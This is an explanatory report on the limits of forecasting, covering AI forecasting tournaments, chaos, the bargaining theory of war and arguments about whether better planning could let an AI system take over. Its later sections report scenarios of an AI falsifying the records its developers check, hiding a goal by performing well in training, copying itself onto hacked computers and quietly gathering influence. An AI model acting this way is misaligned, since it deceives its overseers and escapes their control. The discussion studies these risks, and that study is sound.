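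*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports a test in which an AI system from the start-up Samaya predicted company earnings more accurately than Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. But companies often report slightly higher earnings than analysts expect, so adding a little to every Wall Street estimate might also have improved many of them.

The tournaments also tested only short-term forecasts. The spring 2026 FutureEval questions all had answers within about five months, and Liptay and colleagues' questions had answers within about 11 weeks. A tie over these periods doesn't show that AI systems would match people on forecasts several years ahead.

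### A test on conflict zones

A system that does well on average may still do badly on wars that receive little news coverage. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, July 2026) tested two older models on 22 countries. For each country and month, the models had to predict whether deaths from fighting over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

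Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven thinly covered countries, but violence escalated in only 53. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four heavily covered countries. It was right in 115 but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

The table's last column shows the F1 score, which combines the share of escalations a method predicted with the share of its warnings that were correct. Higher scores are better. The statistical formula used 11 measures of recent violence, and its inputs did not identify the country.

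| Method | Caught in thinly covered countries | Caught in heavily covered countries | F1 score, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always saying yes | 100% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Statistical formula | 64% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 100% | 40% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 60% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Llama, with event counts | 40% | 60% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 15% | 60% | 0.17 |

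Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. But in the first test they received only the country's name and the dates, so they could hardly tell a quiet month from a dangerous one. With only that information, a sensible forecaster might have given Myanmar much the same probability every month. Llama's answers were still poor, because answering "no" every time would have been right about three times out of four in the thinly covered countries.

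Nemkova then gave the models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. This helped GPT-4o predict three of the five escalations in heavily covered countries, but it made both models less accurate overall. The comparison with the formula was still uneven because the formula used deaths and data from the most recent month, and the models were given neither.

Both models date from 2024, and neither could search the web. Nemkova did not test newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The results are a good reason to test current systems on neglected wars, but they don't show how well those systems would do. Even the formula, which scored best, was wrong in about seven out of ten warnings.

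### Data leakage

Researchers often test AI systems on past events because they can score the forecasts immediately. These tests are vulnerable to data leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system through its training data or a web page published after the event. Liptay and colleagues note that researchers have found leakage in the method used in Phan and colleagues' *LLMs are superhuman forecasters* (2024). The study of language models in the Iran war seems to have had a similar problem.

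To keep outcomes from leaking to the models, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,000 web pages for each question when they wrote it in October 2025, and let the models search only those pages. They also used only models whose training data ended before that month. They excluded Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, after a trial showed signs of leakage.

Newer training data can help a model forecast events even if it doesn't know their outcomes. FutureSearch points out that Claude Opus 5 knew more about the news of spring 2026 than models with older training data, which could have helped it search for the right things in a test on that period.

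FutureEval and ForecastBench avoid leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. But researchers must wait for the outcomes, and they can't repeat a test under the same conditions because the news will have changed. Saved web pages let them rerun a forecast and see where the reasoning went wrong.

### Mistakes about leaders' intentions

Liptay and colleagues used their saved pages to study such mistakes. Their breakdown of the scores implies that always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.20. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, which shows skill because lower is better. They also built a stronger system, which scored 0.119 on most of the same questions and was much more likely to discuss how its forecast might be wrong.

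Experienced human forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which Claude had done especially badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the stronger system. They judged most of its forecasts to be good, but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Where the errors were about the world rather than forecasting technique, Claude had generally misjudged what political or business leaders wanted or whether they would do what they said.

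In one case, Nigerian university lecturers were on a two-week strike, and the question was whether their union would call another one before the end of 2025. Claude gave this a 72% chance, largely because the union's president had said the next strike would be "total". Claude also read his statement that the union would meet before deciding, but left it out of its final reasoning. The stronger system gave a 30% chance, noting that talks were making progress and that universities would soon close for Christmas. The union settled without another strike.

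Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill by the end of the year. Claude ran 17 searches on the bill's number and progress and gave it a 30% chance. Its reasoning left out the COP30 climate summit, which Brazil was about to host and which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. The stronger system took the summit into account and gave 70%. The bill passed 12 days before the summit. In a second run, Claude found information about the summit but still gave 35%.

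The experts who expected Vladimir Putin not to invade Ukraine also misjudged a leader's reasoning, so this weakness isn't unique to AI systems. No people answered Liptay and colleagues' questions, so the study can't show whether people make such mistakes less often. The researchers chose the 130 questions based on their outcomes, which makes the stronger system look better than it would on a random sample.

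### Parity and superhuman foresight

The tournament results show that AI systems can match a small team of excellent forecasters on clearly worded questions with near deadlines, and at far lower cost. Liptay and colleagues' agents usually took five or six minutes and cost between $0.15 and $0.50 per question. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A government could use AI to get forecasts on hundreds of questions that it would never have paid people to answer. Its rivals could do the same, since even hobbyists can build strong bots and built seven of the ten best in spring 2026.

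Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench has shown that AI systems are clearly more accurate than the best people, which superhuman foresight would require. The bots' rapid gains up to spring 2026 may mean that they will soon overtake the best people, or both may be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from public information. The stronger system in Liptay and colleagues' study shows that there was still room to improve on Claude Opus 4.6, but without human forecasts on the same questions, the study can't show how much more accurate than the best people a system could be.

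People and AI systems can also make the same errors, so equal scores don't show that either is reliable. Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one.

The tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen, not what would happen under each of several policies. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. An AI system that accurately puts the chance of war at 30% may therefore be no better than a good analyst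 at judging how much an air strike would change that chance.

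## Why accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead

AI systems have tied with the best human forecasters on questions that resolved within a few months. The effects of a war or a policy can take decades to appear, and forecasts that far ahead tend to be less accurate. Better intelligence could remove some of the error, but the rest would remain no matter how good the data and the model were.

### Forecasts over 25 years

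Few researchers have scored political forecasts that look decades ahead. While researching *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers after the last period ended in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

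The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). The last column is the score from using the actual frequency of change as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

| Subject and period | Cases that changed | Specialists | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
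| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years at 72% for countries that did and 9% for countries that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

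Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because the science of border changes is less developed. Engineers know what a country needs to build a bomb, but political scientists have no comparably firm rules for when a border will move.

Errors grew partly because more things change in 25 years than in five, which also made the base rate less accurate. But the border forecasters' advantage over the base rate also shrank, from an error about a third lower at five years to one about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was still only half the base rate's.

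Some of the error may have come from faulty arithmetic. If a country has a constant 20% chance of breaking up in any five-year period, its chance of breaking up within 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people who began with a five-year forecast of 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies. They could correct this without new information about the countries, although real risks may not stay constant.

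The evidence is thin. Every case of a new nuclear power in the data came from the same three countries. Participants reported for themselves whether they were specialists, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, so the results probably overstate how accurate long-range forecasting is in general.

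### Missing data and irreducible uncertainty

In 1962, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Brenner (2026) explains in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that the United States had flown no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days, so the analysts had no photographs and relied on past Soviet behaviour. A photograph would have corrected their error because the missiles already existed, but it could not have shown how the Soviet leader would respond to a blockade that the United States had not yet ordered.

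As a deadline approaches, people make decisions they hadn't made before, and a spy or a journalist can then find out what they decided. Some of the uncertainty that no information could have reduced a year earlier can now be reduced by finding the right information. This may be one reason the Good Judgment Project's forecasts improved so much in a question's last week.

### How small errors grow

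In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

where e₀ is the error at the start. Suppose analysts overestimate the size of a rebel army by 1%, and the resulting error in their forecast doubles every two months. After a year, the forecast is off by 64%. Data ten times as precise would cut the starting error to 0.1%, but the forecast would be just as far off only 6.6 months later, because 2 × log₂ 10 is about 6.6. Data a thousand times as precise would buy about 20 months. An AI planner would face the same arithmetic.

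The two-month figure is invented, and errors in political forecasts may not grow at a steady rate. Some may shrink, because some forces push a society back towards its earlier course. Averages can also stay predictable when details don't. For example, July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, but nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

### What AI has done for hurricane forecasts

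AI has measurably improved forecasts of the weather, which is a chaotic system. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published results for its WeatherNext model in the journal *Nature*. The model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are on average as accurate as earlier two-day forecasts, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026). Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) equates the gain with roughly a decade of ordinary progress.

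The model has also done well on new storms. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that the model's storm track forecasts had been more accurate that year than the official US ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first showed it heading towards Louisiana.

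The AI model relies on largely the same observations as conventional models, so earlier forecasters had not reached the limit that chaos sets. But it extended useful forecasts by only a day. A similar proportional gain in politics would turn a forecast useful for two months into one useful for three.

The gain in politics could be smaller or larger than that. It could be smaller because political forecasters have much less to learn from. Weather forecasters have decades of detailed measurements of a system whose physical laws don't change, and they find out within days whether they were right. Political forecasts can also change the events they predict, which hurricane forecasts can't do. The gain could be larger because nobody has refined political models as thoroughly as weather models, so more avoidable errors may remain.

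### When people react to forecasts

Brenner points out that governments adjust to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining. Suppose an agency publishes the chance of a riot, and the police send more officers when the published figure is higher. The true chance is 80% if the agency publishes 0%, and it falls by 6 points for every 10 points added to the published figure. The agency can still be accurate by publishing 50%, because the police response then lowers the true chance to 50%. To find that number, it must know how the police will react.

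Forecasting is harder when an opponent wants to surprise the forecaster. Suppose an attacker can cross a river at either of two equally good bridges, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. If the defender could predict the choice from past attacks, the attacker would do better to choose by tossing a coin. No forecast made before the toss could then be right more than half the time, however much the defender knew about past attacks. A spy who learned the result could still predict the attack correctly, unless the attacker saw the defender's troops moving and changed the plan.

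A forecast that an attack is unlikely can make the attack more attractive. Brenner cites Handel's paradox, in which a very risky attack seems unlikely, so the target prepares less and the attack becomes less risky. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable.

### Why the wars that happen are hard to foresee

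The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is a puzzle because fighting destroys lives and wealth. If both sides knew how a war would end, they could agree to a similar settlement without fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, applied this argument to forecasting. When leaders bargain, they will take into account whatever both sides can foresee, so the wars that do happen will mostly come from things they could not foresee.

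Gartzke illustrates this with two countries, A and B, dividing $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. Fighting would cost A $20, so war is worth $30 to A on average (0.5 × 100 − 20). If A knows that fighting would also cost B $20, it knows that both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose A knows only that B's cost is between $0 and $50, with every value equally likely. B has a reason to claim a low cost, so A can't rely on what B says. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

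| A's demand | B fights if its cost is below | Chance of war | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | 0% | $50.00 |
| $65 | $15 | 30% | $54.50 |
| $75 | $25 | 50% | $52.50 |

A does best by demanding $65 and accepting a 30% risk of war. Gartzke originally put the risk in this kind of example at 50%, which would make war as unpredictable as a coin toss. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected the mistake. If fighting cost A only $10, it would demand $70 and the risk would rise to 40%. An outsider who knows the costs can therefore predict which disputes are more likely to lead to war, but not which of several similar disputes will.

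The remaining uncertainty comes from missing data, since B knows how much a war would hurt it. But if A's spies found this out, A would demand slightly less than the amount that would make B fight, and there would be no war. A neutral country with the same information could predict whether war would break out, as long as it kept the information to itself.

This selection may also help explain why experts forecast the course of wars so poorly. If governments usually settle disputes when the result of a war would be obvious, a larger share of the wars they do fight will be hard to predict. The argument doesn't fit every case, since the 1991 Gulf War was fought even though most experts expected the American-led coalition to defeat Iraq.

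Gartzke also assumes that leaders use their information well. Driedger and Polianskii's account of Russia's decision to invade Ukraine suggests that a government can ignore evidence it has, and outsiders may then be able to foresee its mistake. Fearon also described wars in which a country attacks a rising rival because it can't trust the rival's promises. Both sides might see such a war coming. Gartzke replies that these wars should be rare, because they would be long and costly enough for leaders to prefer a deal.

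### Why the size of a war is so uncertain

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. That one war adds about 175,000 deaths to the average for all 95. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme cases are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate implies that

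P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^(−0.53)

Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of war sizes accounts for roughly three times as many deaths as the range below it, so the average depends mostly on the few largest wars and can jump when another very large war occurs. Clauset compares this to a country with the same average height as the United States, where 180 million people are 17 centimetres tall and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Measuring a thousand people there could still give a badly wrong average.

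Such data also make it hard to tell whether the world has become more peaceful. Clauset calculates a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years if the historical pattern continues. The relative peace after 1945 doesn't contradict this. Of the simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% had a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The post-war pattern would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change.

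Other statisticians do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) looked at wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, along with others in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones. If so, Clauset's 43% is probably too high, but there have been too few enormous wars to say by how much.

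The death toll of an individual war is hard to forecast because it can multiply from one year to the next. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that each additional year of a war carries a roughly 10% risk that the annual death toll will about double and a 1% risk that it will rise at least tenfold. They used this pattern to simulate hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of which killed between 1,000 and 1,000,000 people. The range is this wide partly because the model used little information about each country besides its population. Clauset and colleagues expect that details of a particular conflict, such as its geography and the strength of each side, could narrow the forecasts.

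### Why human error doesn't show where the limit is

Some of a forecaster's error comes from irreducible uncertainty and some from avoidable mistakes. The border forecasters scored 0.15 at 25 years, so the irreducible part was probably no larger than that and could have been much smaller. On nuclear weapons, for example, non-specialists scored 0.08 at 25 years while specialists scored 0.05, so knowledge that already existed in 1988 and 1997 could have removed more than a third of the non-specialists' error.

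Researchers can measure the limit in a simulation by replaying it many times, but they can't replay history. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years. The nuclear specialists had put the risk for the first ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others. They scored better because no nuclear war happened, and would have scored worse if one had.

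### What stays predictable for decades

Forecasts can stay accurate for decades when most of what determines the outcome already exists. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. Assuming no change would have given a figure 33% too low. Many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecast was made, as had most of the parents of the rest.

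Nuclear status and borders also change slowly. Even among cases that Tetlock and colleagues chose because a change seemed possible, 88% of nuclear statuses and 77% of borders were the same 25 years later. The researchers suggest that countries' rankings by income, life expectancy or corruption might be similarly predictable, but did not test this. A planner can rely on most borders staying the same for 25 years, but will find it much harder to predict which ones will move.

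## How much advantage better planning could give an AI system

If nobody can predict events beyond a certain point, greater intelligence doesn't help a planner see past it. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* to argue that long-term planning would not give even a very capable AI system a decisive advantage over people. They were responding to a scenario in which an AI system with its own goals outplans humanity and takes control, much as a chess program can sacrifice its queen for reasons its opponent understands only later.

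AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes an extreme version of this scenario. An AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, which starts a chain of events too complex for any human to follow. AI Impacts objects that even unlimited intelligence could not make some predictions reliably, apparently including some about human brains.

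### Barak and Edelman's argument

Their argument has four premises:

1. Forecasting errors grow with time until they level off at the error of some simple rule. Beyond that horizon, extra intelligence doesn't improve a forecast.
2. The strategies of companies and countries succeed or fail over years, and much of what decides the result lies beyond the horizon. Extra intelligence therefore helps a leader less than it helps an engineer, whose work others can test straight away.
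3. People will have powerful AI tools for short tasks such as writing software, and these tools won't need long-term goals of their own.
4. An AI system that tried to take control would have to defeat people equipped with such tools, not people working unaided.

Barak and Edelman conclude that a powerful AI system with long-term goals would have no insurmountable advantage. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build one. The takeover scenario also requires that only systems of this kind be powerful in the areas that matter, which they doubt.

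Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which its human boss can understand and check. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can summarise, because its only justification is a huge tree of possible moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where events are far less predictable than in games.

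A business simulation partly supports them. In an experiment reported by Cambridge Judge Business School in 2024, AI models competed with people in a simulated car industry. The models did better on profit and market share but coped badly with disruptions that nobody could have foreseen. Their problem may therefore have been slow adjustment rather than poor foresight, and newer models may adjust better.

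Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders is weaker. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the cleverest 0.1% of people. In Swedish army tests, future chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much.

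That doesn't follow if the job needs several talents. Suppose success depends equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and the 1% of people with the highest totals become chief executives. Their totals would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, but their intelligence would average only about 0.9 above, close to the Swedish figure. More intelligence would still make each of them better at the job. Edelman later conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay, but added that AI tools might give a human executive the same benefit as extra intelligence.

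### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of what happens depends on chance and that people already forecast it nearly as well as possible.

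The prediction has held so far, since AI systems had only tied with Metaculus's team of expert forecasters by summer 2026. But AI systems that were still improving would also tie with the experts at some point before overtaking them. They had been 20 points behind a year earlier, so two tied seasons don't show that they have stopped improving.

It is also unclear what would count as "meaningfully" better. The summer result is consistent with a true lead of up to about six points for either side. A six-point lead would mean giving the actual outcome a probability about 6% higher, such as 64% instead of 60%. That might make a trader a lot of money but not change the decision of a president who would act only at 75%.

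There is some evidence that forecasts can be more accurate than those of trained people. Superforecasters' errors in the Good Judgment Project were a third lower than those of ordinary trained teams, so training alone left much avoidable error. AI has also improved hurricane forecasts that experts had refined for decades. Neither result shows how much geopolitical forecasts could improve on those of the best human teams.

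### Could skill at short tasks be enough?

An AI system might not need a long plan to take control. One participant in an online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that a system with no advantage in complex, long-term planning would avoid it. The system could instead use its engineering skill to break into as many computers as possible and run copies of itself there.

Barak answered that defenders would have AI tools too. Attackers and defenders already race to find the same weaknesses in software, and he expected this race to continue without necessarily favouring either side. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that defenders might win in computer security even against more capable attackers, though he thought other weak points would be harder to protect.

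Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people could always tell their tools what to protect against. Barak replied that hacking is a well-defined task, because anyone can run an attack program to see whether it works. Kosoy answered that a proof that software is secure may assume that the hardware behaves perfectly, and that checking a defence against biological attack is harder still. The third premise therefore looks stronger for software than for biology.

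Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that an AI system was unlikely to defeat humanity with a scheme too clever to understand. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10–20%. One reason was that if AI systems become much better than people at short tasks, people will need other AI systems to guard against them, and those systems may have the same faults.

Christiano also described how training on short tasks could give a system long-term goals. Suppose developers reward a system for writing software that seems to work well in its first hour of use. The system may learn to falsify the records that the developers check. If they discover this a month later and penalise the system, it may stop falsifying records, or it may learn to do so only in ways that nobody will ever discover. To avoid ever being discovered, it has to choose actions for their effects long after the hour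 is over. Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

A system might also acquire a long-term goal by accident during training. It would then have a reason to perform well, so that its developers don't change the goal, and they couldn't distinguish its behaviour from that of a system that only pursues a good score. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

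Barak suggested dividing the work among several AI systems. One might propose a feature for a website, another write the code and a third look for faults. Each would have its own measurable target, such as how fast the site loads. Christiano liked the approach but wasn't sure how far it would work. He compared it to laypeople supervising Amazon's senior engineers when the engineers care only about looking good that day.

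Better evidence on how far ahead anyone can forecast would not settle these disagreements, because they are about training and security. For example, an AI system that could not predict next year's wars might still be able to break into a power station.

### Some things accumulate predictably

Kosoy also challenged the first premise. Chaos makes the details of a system unpredictable when the system keeps returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. Technology and wealth, however, have grown for centuries without settling into a fixed range. A planner can aim to have more of both in 20 years without predicting what happens in between.

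Barak replied that a forecast has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and a chaotic part, which is just noise in the long run. If so, a cleverer forecaster gains little from the trends, because everyone can see them.

Two planners who see the same trend can use it very differently. If they start with equal resources, and one increases its resources by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the first will have about 2.5 times as much as the second after 20 years. To grow faster, the first planner needs patience and good short-term decisions, but not better long-term forecasts than the second.

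Another participant in the discussion thought that an AI system with mediocre long-term planning might therefore just gather money and influence, which would help with almost any goal and might not look suspicious. It could wait until it was strong enough to win quickly. One of the essay's authors asked why an AI system would be more likely to succeed at this than an equally ambitious person with AI tools. The participant agreed that a person might succeed too. On this view, Barak and Edelman's argument makes AI systems seem less different from people with AI tools but doesn't rule out a takeover.

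### Seeing further than a rival

A planner who can't predict far ahead may still win by predicting slightly better than the other side. For example, a general who can forecast the weather one day further ahead than the enemy can choose a better day to attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's forecast starts with a 1% error that doubles every two months, while a simple rule is always off by 40%. A planner with data ten times as precise starts with a 0.1% error. Both switch to the simple rule once it is more accurate than their own forecasts.

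| Months ahead | Rival's error | Better-informed planner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 18 | 40% | 40% |

At 18 months the two planners predict equally well, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But between about 11 and 17 months, the better-informed planner can still predict better than the simple rule, while its rival can't. That advantage matters only if someone can win something lasting during that period.

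Barak and Edelman's third premise is the best answer to this. If the rival has an equally good AI tool, the window disappears. The window would stay open if one company or government had a much better system than everyone else and kept it to itself. There is little sign of such a lead in forecasting so far, since hobbyists built most of the best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournaments. But those tournaments include only the systems that people choose to enter.

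*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit what a far more intelligent system could do, but argues that these limits wouldn't stop it from outsmarting people and taking over. One of its examples is pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would let a forecaster predict only four more collisions. But a good player can watch the ball and hit it again when it comes back, without predicting the whole game.

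### Do people already plan about as well as anyone could?

Kosoy saw no reason to think that evolution had brought human brains near the limits of planning ability. Another participant pointed out that a chief executive can read perhaps 1,000 pages a day, mostly summaries that other people have written. The participant roughly estimated that an AI system running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much, and might notice patterns in customers' behaviour that don't appear in any summary.

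Barak and Edelman could reply that a human executive would have AI tools to find those patterns. The participant thought this reply led to a dilemma. If someone at the top has to combine the findings, an AI system that can take in far more of them should do it better. If nobody has to combine them, the tools are already making the strategy and the human executive is in charge in name only.

The second possibility is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman's distinction between advisers and executives. A president who approves every recommendation because the adviser is usually right keeps the formal power to decide but may rarely use it. The distinction holds only if people understand the advice well enough to reject it when it is bad.

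Barak answered that information processing isn't what limits most leaders. He could imagine a future AI system ten times better than he was at proving theorems, but was not at all sure it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president. He accepted that intelligence far beyond the human range might be different in kind, but said there was no evidence for this. He also thought that people choose leaders largely because they trust them, so an AI system would have to be much better than a human candidate to get the job. Kosoy replied that an AI system could pose as a person or act through one.

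### What a small advantage in accuracy is worth

Suppose one planner makes the right choice 65% of the time and a rival 60% of the time. Over n choices, the better planner's average lead is 0.05n right choices. If all the choices are independent, the standard deviation of the lead, which measures how much luck moves it, is

√(n × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40])

Over 50 choices, the average lead is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.8, so luck can easily reverse the result. Over 500 choices, the average lead is 25 and the standard deviation is only 15.

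| Number of choices | Better planner has more right | Equal | Rival has more right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 50 | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| 500 | 95% | Under 1% | 5% |

If a coin toss settles ties, the better planner comes out ahead about 53% of the time after one choice, 70% after 50 and 95% after 500. A small advantage is therefore worth a lot to a trader or supply officer, who makes many similar decisions, but much less to a government deciding whether to invade a neighbour.

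Fifty choices in a war may depend on only a few beliefs about the enemy. If they depend on five, and each belief determines whether ten choices are all right or all wrong, the choices amount to only five separate tests, and the better planner's chance of coming out ahead falls from 70% to 56%. Counting right choices also treats them as equally important, but being wrong about whether a nuclear power will retaliate matters more than being right about 49 supply routes.

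Accuracy matters more in long plans, because one failed step can ruin the whole plan. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the plan works 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Raising each step's chance to 95% increases the plan's chance to 60%.

Retrying failed steps helps more. If the planner can retry each step once, with the same 90% chance of success, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The ten-step plan then works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), even though the planner predicts no better than before.

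Retrying is less useful against an opponent who learns from the first attempt. Suppose each step of a ten-step plan has a 90% chance of working the first time, but a failure puts the other side on guard and cuts the second attempt's chance to 50%. Each step then works 95% of the time, and the whole plan has about a 60% chance of success. Some failures allow no second attempt because the action, such as an invasion, can't be undone.

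A planner who can recover from mistakes also doesn't need to see all ten steps in advance. It can make a rough plan, carry out the first step, and plan again based on the result. Barak expected AI systems that work for long periods to operate roughly this way, making progress in short stages that people can understand. He gave the example of a self-driving car that gets from New York to Los Angeles by completing many short stretches of road. Working in stages would make such a system easier to supervise, but also less dependent on long-range forecasts.

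### Prediction and judgment in war

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think better predictions would make war less decisive. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank. Judgment sets the value of each possible result, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many.

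Suppose a successful strike is worth 10 points and an AI system correctly estimates its chance of success at 60%. If a failed strike loses 10 points, the government should attack, because the chance of success is above 50%. If a failed strike loses 30 points, the government should not attack, because the chance would have to be above 75%. The government also needs to know how bad failure would be, and improving the estimate of the chance of success would not help it find that out.

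Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for human judgment to grow as predictions become easier to make, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper. They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard it is to decide what the armed forces want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do best, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
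| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do best, as in strategy and command |

Opponents would also adapt. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. An army facing a system that is good at finding tanks might stop massing tanks and instead spread false information, feed the system misleading data or try to split its owner's alliances. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect such wars to drag on without a clear result.

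This argument is a good reason to doubt that a lead in prediction would quickly win a war, but some of it is out of date. In 2020 most military AI classified images or sorted data. Language models can now discuss what a commander might want and which goals conflict, so they can help with parts of judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay left to people.

The argument also assumes that people own the AI system and have to tell it what to value. An AI system pursuing its own goals would not need a general to set them, so a shortage of human judgment wouldn't limit it. But it would still have too little data about a new kind of war, and its opponents would still try to change the problem.

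### Speed, coordination, secrecy and control

Forecasting tournaments test foresight, which is only one of the advantages a planner might have. Forecasters answer questions that other people chose, and they can't influence the events they predict. An AI system could forecast no better than people and still have other advantages as a planner.

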